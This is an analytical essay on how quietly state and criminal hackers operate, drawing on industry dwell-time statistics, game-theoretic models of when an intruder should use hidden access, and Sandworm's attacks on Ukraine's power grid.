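Despite Volt Typhoon's precautions, Lumen detected its intrusions and warned hundreds of victims over three years. The investigations that followed uncovered the zero-days. The victims included telephone companies, defence contractors, government bodies and utilities, with clusters in Hawaii, California and Texas. Unnamed sources told DiMolfetta that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

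The hackers' discipline may have helped the researchers. Horka told Kapko that the hackers consistently reserved particular types of device for particular positions in the chain. Such a habit can persist even when every address changes, and a company that carries traffic between the devices is well placed to notice it.

Horka also warned that Lumen's count of Volt Typhoon's activity is incomplete. The hundreds of warnings show that Silent Train could be detected, but nobody can say whether it halved the hackers' chance of discovery or cut it by far more without knowing how many chains Lumen missed. The warnings did not make the hackers stop. Lumen says it quietly disrupted the network throughout, and the group kept finding new zero-days into 2026.

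For most of that time Lumen said nothing in public. When Lumen privately warns a victim, the hackers learn little except that they have lost access there. A published report also helps organisations that Lumen can't identify, but the hackers can learn from it which habits to change. After October 2026 they have good reason to stop reserving devices for fixed positions, if that practice exposed them.

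In August 2026 the United States disrupted a supplier of relay networks, a more ambitious target than a single botnet. Horka thinks the hard part of stopping Silent Train is removing the hackers' ability to rebuild it. Removing a supplier could do this to any group that depends on one. It would do less against hackers who break into devices themselves whenever they need a relay chain, as Lumen says Volt Typhoon does. The KV takedown also appeared successful within two months, even though its replacement was already in use.

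## Are intrusions as a whole getting quieter?

The cases so far follow a few groups of hackers, but security companies also publish yearly statistics on all the intrusions they investigate. The best-known figures seem to conflict. Defenders find intruders much sooner than they did ten years ago, which suggests that intruders have become noisier or defenders have got better at finding them. But a smaller share of the attacks they detect involve malware, which suggests that intruders have become quieter.

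### Fifteen years of dwell time

Mandiant has the longest series, which gives the median dwell time for each year. It also records how often victims found the intrusion themselves rather than hearing about it from someone else, such as the police, a security company, or an attacker demanding a ransom.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
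| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Dwell time fell by more than 90% between 2015 and 2024, but victims did not get steadily better at finding intruders before anyone else did. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52% in 2025, which Mandiant takes as a sign of improvement, but it was higher in five earlier years. Victims did get faster at finding intruders themselves, with median dwell time in those cases falling from 56 days in 2015 to 9 days in 2025.

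Ransomware accounts for some of the short stays, because the attackers reveal themselves when they demand money. In 2025, 44% of ransomware victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. In those cases, dwell time measures how long the attackers took to finish. But ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations that year, and defenders discovered 59% of the other intrusions within a month, so the median would be under 30 days even without ransomware.

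The share of the cases that lasted more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14. When it announced the figures, it said the rise probably reflected attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs and earn money for the regime. These workers don't need to break in, because the employer gives them a valid account. Espionage and IT-worker cases each had a median dwell time of 122 days, so more of them would raise the overall median even if spies were no quieter than before.

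The change in the mix of cases is the better explanation. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while the share of profit-seeking groups fell from 55% to 41%. These percentages count groups, so they are only a rough guide to the number of intrusions. The share of intrusions lasting over six months also fell, from 13.4% to 11.6%, when one would expect it to rise if attackers in general had become better at hiding. The growth was in stays of between a week and six months. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median stay fell from 27 days to 20.

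A change in what Mandiant counted probably explains another apparent sign of stealth. For intrusions that victims heard about from outside, Mandiant's median time to detection more than doubled, from 11 days in 2024 to 25. The 2024 figure seems to include ransom notes, which arrive quickly. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave separate medians for that year of 26 days for warnings from outside organisations and 5 days for messages from attackers. Comparing only the warnings, the median barely changed, from 26 days to 25.

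### Fewer attacks with malware

CrowdStrike sells EDR, and its analysts hunt for intruders on customers' systems. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has two measures relevant to attackers' behaviour. The first concerns malware-free detections, in which the attacker used no malware and often used a stolen password and ordinary administrative tools. The second is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move beyond the first machine after getting into it. CrowdStrike publishes the average breakout time for criminals only.

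| Year | Share of detections that were malware-free | Average breakout time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51% | – |
| 2021 | 62% | 98 |
| 2022 | 71% | 84 |
| 2023 | 75% | 62 |
| 2024 | 79% | 48 |
| 2025 | 82% | 29 |

The rise in malware-free detections fits the adaptation hypothesis, but it could also come from better detection. Suppose half of all attackers use no malware. A company that catches every attacker with malware but only half of the others will report a malware-free share of one third. If it then learns to catch them all, the share rises to one half, even though attackers' methods haven't changed. In addition, CrowdStrike counts detections rather than intrusions, and one intrusion can produce several detections.

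An attack without malware can still be conspicuous. In 2025 a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER made little effort to hide an attack that would count as malware-free. The group persuaded an employee of an American law firm to share control of a computer through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. In under three minutes the criminals had downloaded WinSCP, a legitimate file-transfer program, and tried to send files out with it. When the firewall blocked the connection, they switched to Google Drive. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the criminals had finished copying the files.

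Mandiant's investigators still find plenty of malware. They identified 224 malware families (groups of programs that share much of their code) in 2025, up from 205 in 2024. But the most familiar family, BEACON, has nearly disappeared, falling from 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 to 2% in 2025. BEACON is a backdoor that comes with Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for red teams that criminals and spies also use.

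Attackers probably dropped BEACON at least partly because so many defenders had learned to recognise it. That would be adaptation, but some of the replacements also come from outside the victim's systems. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of 661 cases, reports that the use of Impacket rose by 83% in a year, while the use of Microsoft's own programs rose by only 19%. Impacket is a free collection of programs for communicating with Windows machines, and it needs the programming language Python. Most office computers can do without Python, and Sophos recommends blocking it wherever staff don't need it.

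In research covering earlier years, Barr-Smith and colleagues found that malware from state-linked groups used built-in tools nearly three times as often as ordinary malware did. They used records of what each program did on an isolated test machine. About 2% of harmless programs used the same tools, which helps explain why antivirus vendors feared false alarms. Some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a test machine, so the true rates for malware were probably higher.

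Most of the study does not track change over time, but it compares two pieces of malware from Turla, a Russian espionage group. The 2018 malware used built-in tools more than the 2014 malware did. The adaptation hypothesis predicts this kind of change within a group. But two programs are a small sample, and the study has no data on whether Turla's targets had improved their defences in between.

### Are criminals and spies diverging?

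Mandiant sees a "clear divergence in adversary pacing". Criminals try to do damage quickly and destroy the victim's means of recovery, while spies and North Korean IT workers try to stay as long as possible.

Its most striking evidence is how quickly criminal groups now hand off access to one another. Many ransomware attacks begin with one group breaking in and another taking over. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for anyone to study a network and negotiate a sale. Mandiant explains that the first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums, but now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, sometimes automatically.

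The hand-off time therefore measures how criminals organise their business. The second group can start at once or wait. Defenders found 56.5% of ransomware intrusions within a week in 2024 and 48.1% in 2025, so there is no sign that these attacks became shorter overall. But the sample may be small, since the 2025 percentages would fit as few as 27 cases. The faster hand-off still matters to defenders, because an alert about a minor infection used to give them several hours before a more dangerous group arrived, and now that group may already have a way in.

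Breakout times are better evidence that criminals are speeding up. The average fell by about 70% in four years, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. Attackers may be responding to defences, because an attacker who expects EDR to raise an alert has reason to hurry. But CrowdStrike doesn't compare well-defended victims with others, and better attack tools would make attackers faster whatever the defences.

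CrowdStrike (2026), which sells AI-based defences, linked the increase in speed to AI in its press release. Breakout times were already falling between 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were widely used, so AI can't be the whole explanation. In its cases for the year to October 2025, Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video, although it notes that such use is hard to prove.

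There is less evidence that spies are slowing down. They stay much longer than most criminals, as the 122-day median shows, and the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average, but a single year's figure can't show a trend. In 2013 the median for all of Mandiant's cases was 229 days. If most of those cases were espionage, which is plausible because Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit that year, the spies who are discovered now stay for less time than they used to. The gap between spies and criminals may have widened only because criminals got faster.

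### Does round-the-clock monitoring shorten the stay?

Sophos publishes one of the few comparisons between victims with and without constant monitoring. Some of its customers pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which outside analysts monitor their systems day and night and act on alerts. Other organisations call Sophos in to investigate after noticing a problem. The median dwell time in the latest data was two days for the MDR customers and five for the others. The previous year's medians were one and seven days, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*.

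Monitoring at night should help, because attackers prefer to strike when nobody is working. Sophos found that criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. About 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so the preference is smaller than 88% suggests.

But the two groups of victims differ in more than their monitoring. Organisations that pay for MDR may have better security in other ways. MDR analysts also catch small intrusions that an unmonitored company might never notice, and these short cases lower the median. The gap may have narrowed in the latest year partly because Sophos began offering investigations by the hour, which brought in smaller cases from companies without MDR.

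Separating the cases by type makes the comparison fairer. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) gives Sophos's earlier figures as three days with MDR and four without for ransomware, and one day with MDR and eleven and a half without for other intrusions. The difference was small for ransomware, which both groups of victims were likely to report because it is hard to miss. This comparison could still understate the benefit of MDR, because a ransomware attack that analysts stop before encryption may be counted as another kind of intrusion.

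Sophos suggests that the pressure to outrun defenders may lead attackers to "make more noise than they might want or intend". This is the exposure hypothesis, but Sophos offers it only as a possibility and did not measure noise. Its other findings suggest that most attackers felt little pressure to change. The 15 Microsoft programs they misused most ranked in nearly the same order as the year before. In 59% of cases, the victim had not set up multi-factor authentication or had set it up incompletely. Most victims were also small, and 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees. These cases can't show how attackers respond to strong defences, because few of the victims had strong defences.

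### The intrusions that nobody found

All these statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose intruders break into 100 networks, and defenders find the 40 loud intrusions after 10 days each but never find the 60 quiet ones. The median dwell time of the known intrusions is 10 days.

Then the defenders improve their hunting and find all 60 quiet intruders, each after 400 days. The statistics now cover 40 stays of 10 days and 60 of 400 days, so the median rises to 400 days. The defenders have gone from finding 40% of the intruders to finding all of them, but the higher median makes their security look much worse.

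| Quiet intruders found | Intrusions in the statistics | Share of all intruders found | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 10 days |
| 39 | 79 | 79% | 10 days |
| 41 | 81 | 81% | 400 days |
| 60 | 100 | 100% | 400 days |

The median stays at 10 days while the hunters find the first 39 quiet intruders, then jumps to 400 days when they find two more. If the quiet intruders then learn to avoid the hunters completely, the median falls back to 10 days and the defenders appear to be winning.

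Real dwell times are more spread out, so Mandiant's median is unlikely to jump like this. The long fall since 2011 is probably at least partly real, because other companies have seen something similar. The median at Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 7 in 2024. But both series mainly measure how quickly defenders catch the intruders they are able to catch, so we can learn little from them about hackers like those behind Silent Train, whose victims often needed an outside company to warn them.

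The small rise in 2025 is particularly hard to interpret. Mandiant counts intrusions in the year it identifies them, so a long espionage case in the 2025 figures may have begun years earlier. The median would rise if spies became quieter and defenders eventually found them, but it would also rise if defenders got better at finding spies whose methods had not changed.

Missing logs can also make intrusions look shorter than they were, as they may have in the BRICKSTORM cases. Sophos found that victims' log retention problems had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours.

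For 2024, the median dwell time was 11 days at Mandiant, 7 at Unit 42 and 2 at Sophos. The figures differ because the companies have different customers and count different kinds of incident, and a change in either can look like a change in the attackers. The companies also sell defences, which gives them a reason to emphasise both how dangerous attackers have become and how much monitoring helps.

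Researchers could get a better estimate by thoroughly searching a random sample of networks every few years, including ones where nobody suspected an intrusion. That would show whether the number of hidden intruders was growing, at least among those a thorough search can find. It would be expensive, and many organisations would hesitate to take part because they might have to tell their customers what the search found.

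## Does stronger defence make an intruder act sooner or wait longer?

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of when somebody with a secret way into a computer system should use it, given that using it may mean losing it. The paper is mainly about unpatched software flaws, but an intruder with a stolen password faces the same question. The model can show how a rational intruder's best choice changes when defences improve. It can't show what hidden intruders are actually waiting for, and neither can statistics about the intrusions that defenders find.

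### When is access worth using?

The model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period, the intruder learns the stakes (*s*), meaning how much they would gain by using the access now. They know how often high stakes come up, but not when.

Persistence (*P*) is the chance that the intruder's access will still work next year if they do not use it. Stealth (*S*) is the same chance if they do use it, and is normally lower because an attack may alert the victim. A discount rate (*w*) of 0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90% as much to the intruder as the same gain today.

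Let *V* be the value of holding the access before the intruder learns the year's stakes. An intruder who uses it gains *s* now and has a chance *S* of still holding it next year, which makes *s* + *wSV* in total. An intruder who waits gets only the future value, *wPV*. Using the access is therefore better when the stakes exceed

*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The threshold *T* is the expected loss from using the access. Using it raises the chance of losing it by *P* − *S*, and keeping it would be worth *wV*, so *T* = (*P* − *S*)*wV*. Axelrod and Iliev found the best threshold by comparing every possible one in a table, but this formula follows from their equation.

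Defenders can change *P* and *S* separately. Removing access that an intruder isn't using lowers *P*, and better detection lowers *S*.

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The intruder acts in a fraction 1 − *T* of years, and the average stakes in those years are (1 + *T*)/2. Multiplying the two gives an average gain of (1 − *T*²)/2 a year. Adding the future value of the access gives

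*V* = (1 − *T*²)/2 + (1 − *T*)*wSV* + *TwPV*.

The last two terms add up to *wSV* + *T* × *wV*(*P* − *S*). Since *wV*(*P* − *S*) is *T* itself, this simplifies to

*V* = 1/2 + *T*²/2 + *wSV*.

With *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.5, the rule becomes *T* = 0.36*V*, and solving the two equations gives *V* ≈ 1.035 and *T* ≈ 0.373. Substituting these values back gives 0.36 × 1.035 ≈ 0.373 and 0.5 + 0.373²/2 + 0.45 × 1.035 ≈ 1.035.

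| Defence | *P* | *S* | Threshold *T* | Chance of acting in a given year | Value of access *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 63% | 1.04 |
| Unused access expires | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.92 |
| Defenders detect use better | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 77% | 0.64 |

Making access expire leads an intruder to act early over small stakes, while better detection leads them to save the access for something bigger. These effects hold whatever the spread of stakes. Both measures also make the access less valuable to the intruder, so one who waits longer because of better detection is still worse off than before.

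Axelrod and Iliev found the same pattern with stakes set by the roll of a die. With stealth (*S*) held at half of *P*, the best policy was to use the access on any roll when *P* was 0.1 and to wait for a 4 or higher when *P* was 1. With *P* fixed at 0.8, an intruder with low stealth should wait for a 3 or higher, while one with a stealth of 0.7 or more should never wait.

The second row of the table probably exaggerates the effect of expiry. It lowers *P* but not *S*, which would be right only if passwords expired just when nobody was using them. If expiry reduces both by a third, *S* falls to 0.33 and the threshold is about 0.18. The intruder still acts sooner, but the threshold changes by about a third less.

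### Waiting for a war

An even spread of stakes describes a spy's situation better than a saboteur's. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the biggest events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, which makes waiting more worthwhile. For a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the stakes are about the same every year, so the criminal should use the access at once and for as long as it works, because waiting only delays the same gain. Better detection gives such a criminal no reason to wait, which is consistent with how quickly ransomware crews act.

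Suppose a saboteur has access to a power company and the chance of war each year is 5%. Using the access is worth 100 in a war year and 1 in any other year. With *P* = 0.9, *S* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.9 as before, holding the access is worth about 24 and the threshold for using it is about 8.7, so the saboteur should wait for war.

If the company starts expiring passwords, so that *P* falls to 0.6 and *S* to 0.33, the threshold falls to about 2.5. That is above 1, so the saboteur should still wait. Attacking in peacetime would make sense only if persistence fell below about 0.35, meaning that the saboteur lost unused access in about two years out of three.

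Expiry protects the company in this example mostly by removing the saboteur. The chance that the access survives until a war falls from about 34% to 12%. So for intruders like Volt Typhoon, the exposure hypothesis may be right about the direction of the effect but matter little in practice, unless defenders remove access very aggressively.

In the model, access either survives or is lost, but a real intruder can renew it, as Volt Typhoon apparently did by stealing fresh copies of password databases. Expiring passwords may therefore also make a patient intruder easier to detect without making them attack sooner, as long as somebody is monitoring for the repeat visits.

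### Do real attacks fit the model?

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The first was Stuxnet, the worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They argued that it had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days, and fairly good stealth, because it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also very high, so under the model, the best choice was to use it immediately, which is apparently what happened.

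But their own figures give reason to doubt that persistence was low. They note that other people rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers within three years. At the 5% rate, there is about a 93% chance that nobody else would have found any of Stuxnet's four flaws within a year. Flaws in Windows may not have lasted as long, and the plant could have changed its equipment, but the high stakes seem more likely to explain the timing.

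The second case was Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which spread to 30,000 workstations. It had poor stealth, and the company cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to Iran's wish to show that it would not be passive after Stuxnet. Chinese industrial espionage was harder to explain, because the hackers kept using their access when little was at stake, even though vigilant targets often caught them. Perhaps they expected to lose the access soon anyway, or expected careless targets not to notice.

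The last case is a trade embargo rather than a hack. In 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped its exports of rare-earth materials, which made up 97% of the world total. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again. According to the model, China should have saved it for a bigger dispute.

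These cases are a weak test of the model. Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes partly from what the attackers did, so almost any behaviour could have fitted, and they treated the case that didn't fit as an example of a mistake. A University of Kent blog post said the following week that the variables "never get values" in the case studies and that the formula "isn't used for anything". The second criticism is too harsh, since the formula produced the tables. The post also called the concepts very useful, which seems right. The model is better for working out which way a change in defence shifts an intruder's timing than for predicting the date of an attack.

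In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin objected that the model's stakes are poorly defined, and that every situation looks high-stakes in a tense political setting. They also wanted the model to include losses, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act immediately or never.

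Losses give an intruder a reason to give up. A government that expects criminal charges and a diplomatic row may decide that most access isn't worth using, which could help explain why known Chinese hacking of American companies fell after 2014. Better detection would then discourage attacks partly by making those losses more likely.

Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that drift at random. In their version of the Chinese espionage case, cutting persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 didn't make immediate use attractive, which seems to contradict Axelrod and Iliev. But their formula reduces only the first period's gain to allow for access lost while waiting, and counts later gains as if the access were certain to have survived, so it understates the loss from waiting. They also picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing how the gains had turned out, which a real attacker couldn't do.

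Their more important complaint is about the assumption that the stakes in one period don't depend on those in the last. A crisis over Taiwan would probably build up over weeks or months, and an intruder who saw it coming could wait for the peak. But defenders could see it coming too, and might change every password and disconnect control systems, so persistence would fall just as the stakes rose. An intruder who expected this would have to act early in the crisis, before defenders responded, and neither model accounts for that.

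### Several accounts and uncertain odds

Axelrod and Iliev model an intruder with one way in, but a real intruder with a stolen password database may have dozens. Suppose an intruder holds ten stolen accounts and a clean-up has a 90% chance of removing each one. If the removals are independent, the chance that at least one account survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A defence that works very well against any single account can therefore leave the intruder's overall persistence fairly high, which keeps them willing to wait.

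If an intruder has access to many power companies, attacking one could reveal methods that the others then search for, and the intruder may lose access to several of them. This gives the intruder a reason to wait, and then to use as much of the access as possible at once.

The intruder in the model also knows *P* and *S*. A real intruder has to guess them, and improved defences they don't know about won't change their behaviour, though they may get them caught. A company should therefore keep new detection secret if it wants to catch intruders, but make it known if it would rather discourage them from acting. Publicity could make hidden intruders more patient, which would protect the company today but make them harder to find.

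The model's intruder also doesn't learn from experience. Real intruders do, though they may learn slowly. According to *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, a study of two million attack signatures, criminals who attack the internet at large do best by updating their methods slowly and choosing easy additions. State hackers may adjust sooner because they have more resources and more to lose, but neither group is likely to recalculate a threshold every time a company changes its password policy.

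### When nobody knows who is in control

Defenders make no choices in Axelrod and Iliev's model, but van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) described a game in *FlipIt* where both sides make them. Most of these researchers worked at the security company RSA. *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game, reports that RSA had suffered a targeted attack in 2011.

A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. The defender moves by resetting the password, and the attacker by stealing it. Neither knows who is in control until they make a move themselves. Each tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while keeping the total cost of their moves low.

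This is a good description of a defender's position against an intruder who uses valid credentials. The share of time in control also matters to a saboteur, because it is their chance of having access on the day an unexpected war begins.

Frequent resets can make the attacker give up. Suppose stealing the password costs the attacker as much as ten days of control is worth. If the defender resets it every nine days, the attacker loses money even if they steal each new password immediately. An attacker who can't find out when the last reset happened will on average arrive halfway through the interval, so resets slightly less than twenty days apart would be enough to deter them.

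Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, applied this to the common policy of changing passwords every 90 days and found the policy poor. An attacker who knows the schedule can steal the new password just after each change and keep control almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues recommend changing passwords at random intervals instead, so the attacker can't tell how long a stolen one will last.

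Random resets have limits too. In one of the paper's examples, a reset costs the company $17 and control of an email account is worth $2 a day to either side. If stealing the password costs the attacker $20, random resets averaging one every ten days make the theft unprofitable. If stealing it costs only $4, resetting often enough to drive the attacker away would cost the company more than the account is worth. The company's best option is then to reset about every 289 days on average, which by the paper's formulas leaves the attacker in control about 94% of the time.

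The defender therefore needs resets to be easy and theft to be difficult. Van Dijk and colleagues thought virtual machines would help, because a company can restore one from a clean copy in minutes. Theft is easy for an intruder who already holds other accounts, or who can guess that an employee has changed "Summer2025" to "Autumn2025".

How often a defender needs to replace keys also depends on the attacker's motive. Bowers and colleagues considered a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each worth $4 a year to a thief, and an attack that costs $10,000. Replacing the keys every three months makes the attack unprofitable and costs the company about $4 per key per year. But a foreign government might value the keys at ten times as much, and the company would then have to replace them about every nine days.

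Resetting one password won't return control to the defender if the intruder has another. *FlipThem* allows for this by giving the players several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), the attacker must capture all of them in one version of the game, but only one in another. An intruder living off the land usually needs only one, at least to get back in. A reset may therefore have to cover every account, key and compromised machine at about the same time to put the defender back in control. Littleton's rebuild of its whole network was closer to a move in this game than an ordinary password change is.

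Monitoring also helps in FlipIt, since any information about the other player's moves helps a player time their own. Bowers and colleagues suggest a variant in which the attacker can check whether a stolen password still works, at some risk of being noticed. Unpredictable resets would make a careful intruder check more often, and those checks could leave evidence even when the resets failed to keep the intruder out.

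### Does acting sooner make an attack weaker?

Both models assume that an attack works as soon as the intruder decides to launch it. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argued that hackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control, because their attacks depend on secretly making somebody else's system misbehave. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity covers how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control means control over both the hacked system and what happens as a result.

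An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, and so makes more mistakes and is more likely to get caught. Attacking more systems also gives more people a chance to notice the intrusion. An attack that is both severe and well controlled takes a long time to prepare. Stuxnet, for example, took about five years, and it still spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident, which is how an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

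Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations in Ukraine, including two against the power grid. In the quickest operation, hackers spent three months preparing to disrupt the 2014 presidential election. They attacked the election commission's computers but had missed a security measure, and the commission recovered within 20 hours.

If Maschmeyer is right, intruders whom defenders force to act early will probably do less damage, or damage they didn't intend. Intruders may know this. A half-prepared attack is worth less to them, so it is less likely to exceed the threshold for using their access, and some who expect to lose that access will let it go instead of rushing.

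Pre-positioning lets attackers do the slow part of an operation in advance. A group that has spent years studying a utility could act quickly in a crisis if nobody had found it. Maschmeyer considers early discovery probable in such operations. If the chance of keeping access is 90% each year, the chance of keeping it for five years is 59%. At 60% each year, the five-year chance is 8%.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepted the trade-off between speed, intensity and control but thought Maschmeyer had drawn too much from it. He argued that it isn't peculiar to secret operations, since bomber crews in the Second World War faced it too. He wanted to add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some hackers care about it far more than others. He also argued that studying operations one at a time misses their combined effect, as well as attacks that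 reach thousands of victims through one supplier. Russian spies who broke into the software company SolarWinds, for example, gained access to 18,000 organisations. He suggested that cyberattacks have achieved little so far partly because states have shown restraint, and that a government fighting for survival might not hold back.

In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a hacker may lose the means of attack if the victim finds out, whereas a bomb still explodes if the enemy knows it is coming. He regards secrecy as a requirement for every operation, and the trade-off as a consequence of that requirement. Reaching more victims makes the results harder to control, so it doesn't necessarily help a government achieve a particular aim. He added that higher stakes don't remove these difficulties.

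Healey has the better case on secrecy, at least for the timing of an attack. An intruder can be more or less likely to be noticed, and in Axelrod and Iliev's model that likelihood determines how long they should wait. Maschmeyer's distinction between bombs and hacks is more convincing. But his evidence comes from attacks that happened, so we can't learn much from it about access that a state has held in reserve for a war. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, adds that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work within complex secrecy rules and to assemble enough experts. Those obstacles could also keep a well-hidden intruder from doing much damage.

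The two men also disagreed about a Chinese group's attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Healey, who put the number of affected servers at over 30,000, thought the hackers cared little for secrecy. In Maschmeyer's account, they used zero-days to spy on a few targets, and attacked far more targets only after a security company detected them and published the details. If that order is right, the case is a clear example of falling persistence making intruders louder, because once they expected a patch, they had little reason to save the flaws for later.

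A single patch could close those flaws for every customer who installed it, so the hackers were about to lose access in thousands of places at once. No single fix cancels passwords stolen from a hundred utilities, so an intruder who loses access to one can keep waiting in the other ninety-nine. That intruder would face similar pressure to act only if most of the utilities removed them at about the same time.

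## Can a quiet foothold cause physical damage without giving itself away?

The timing models assume that an intruder with access can attack. At a power company, the intruder must also know what each command will do to the equipment and stop the staff from reversing it. Opening a circuit breaker cuts off the line behind it, but an operator may be able to close it again within minutes. A long outage usually requires disabling the controls as well, and lasting damage requires defeating the devices that protect the machinery.

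The best evidence on how hackers turn access into a physical effect comes from Ukraine. Sandworm, a group in Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked the electricity grid there in 2015, 2016 and 2022, using a different method each time.

### December 2015: the operators' own controls

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a regional electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. At about the same time, the attackers sent commands directly to a second company's control system. Half an hour later, cursors began to move at a third company. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers in a six-hour outage.

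The attackers operated the breakers with legitimate credentials, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial security team. They were living off the land inside OT when they did this, but not when they wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations. Engineers had to drive out and restore power by hand, and they were still operating the substations manually two months later.

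It is uncertain how long the attackers prepared. Idaho National Laboratory traces the intrusion to malicious emails in May 2014, 19 months before the attack, but the first of those emails was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of an industry investigation, reports about six months of undetected reconnaissance.

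The laboratory lists 48 clues that could have appeared before the attack and rates 34 of them as fairly noticeable, an average of about one every 17 days over 19 months. But its analysts drew up the list knowing how the attack had unfolded, so these were not 34 alerts that somebody ignored. Noticing a clue might not have been enough to stop the attack. Sixteen of 52 antivirus products detected the program in the May 2014 email, and it still infected its target.

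*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that the operators could see the attack as it happened and that the Ukrainian press blamed hackers the next day. The analysis is by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS, a training company. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was fully understood only about two months later, when the US government published a formal report.

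### December 2016: purpose-built malware

A year later the attackers automated the work. Idaho National Laboratory's second *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes an attack on Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's transmission grid. The attackers probably got into its office network around February 2016 and began capturing passwords on 1 December. Just before midnight on 17 December they launched malware called Industroyer against one substation outside Kyiv. Parts of the city and the surrounding region lost power for just over an hour.

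Industroyer, the 2016 malware, could send commands in the formats that grid equipment uses. The journalist Kim Zetter told a congressional committee that the 2015 attackers had to sit at their keyboards and issue commands, whereas Industroyer could have run by itself (*Fully Operational*, 2025). Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, titled with another name for Industroyer, describes the malware as a framework for attacking other countries' grids too.

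The malware also tried to disable four protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the attackers wanted staff to restore power by hand while the grid was in an unsafe state, but if that was the plan, it failed.

Ukrenergo issued a statement the next day, and by 11 January the BBC was reporting a cyberattack, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case page from a NATO-affiliated research centre. E-ISAC and SANS later recounted that researchers first described the malware publicly on 12 June 2017, about six months after the attack.

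### October 2022: a function of the control software

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes an attempt in April 2022 to black out part of Ukraine with a new version of the malware. The attempt failed, but by June Sandworm was inside another Ukrainian organisation, where it later used a different method.

Mandiant investigated this intrusion. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, report that the hackers had a web shell on an internet-facing server by June and added a program for relaying their traffic about a month later. They reached the virtualisation host that ran the substations' control server and may have had access to the control system for up to three months. On 10 October they used a program that came with the control software to run a list of commands that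 probably opened breakers.

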